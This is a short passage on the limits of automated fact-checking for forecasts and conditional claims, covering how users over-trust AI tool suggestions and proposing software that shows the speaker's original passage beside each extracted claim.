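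Even if a fact-checking program extracts a forecast perfectly, it won't find decisive evidence at the next stage. The program may report that there isn't enough evidence, which is right but not very helpful, or it may treat a sceptical news story as a refutation. Other programs discard forecasts at the start because nobody can verify them, so the condition gets no attention.

People tend to accept an AI tool's suggestions without checking them, although explanations can help if they are easy to understand and verify. A tool that displayed the speaker's original passage beside the extracted claim would let a user spot a missing "if" in a few seconds. Full Fact has built software to help it respond quickly to new claims. For promises about AI, such software would probably be most useful if it searched new speeches and filings for later versions of a recorded claim and showed each one to a person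 with the surrounding sentences.
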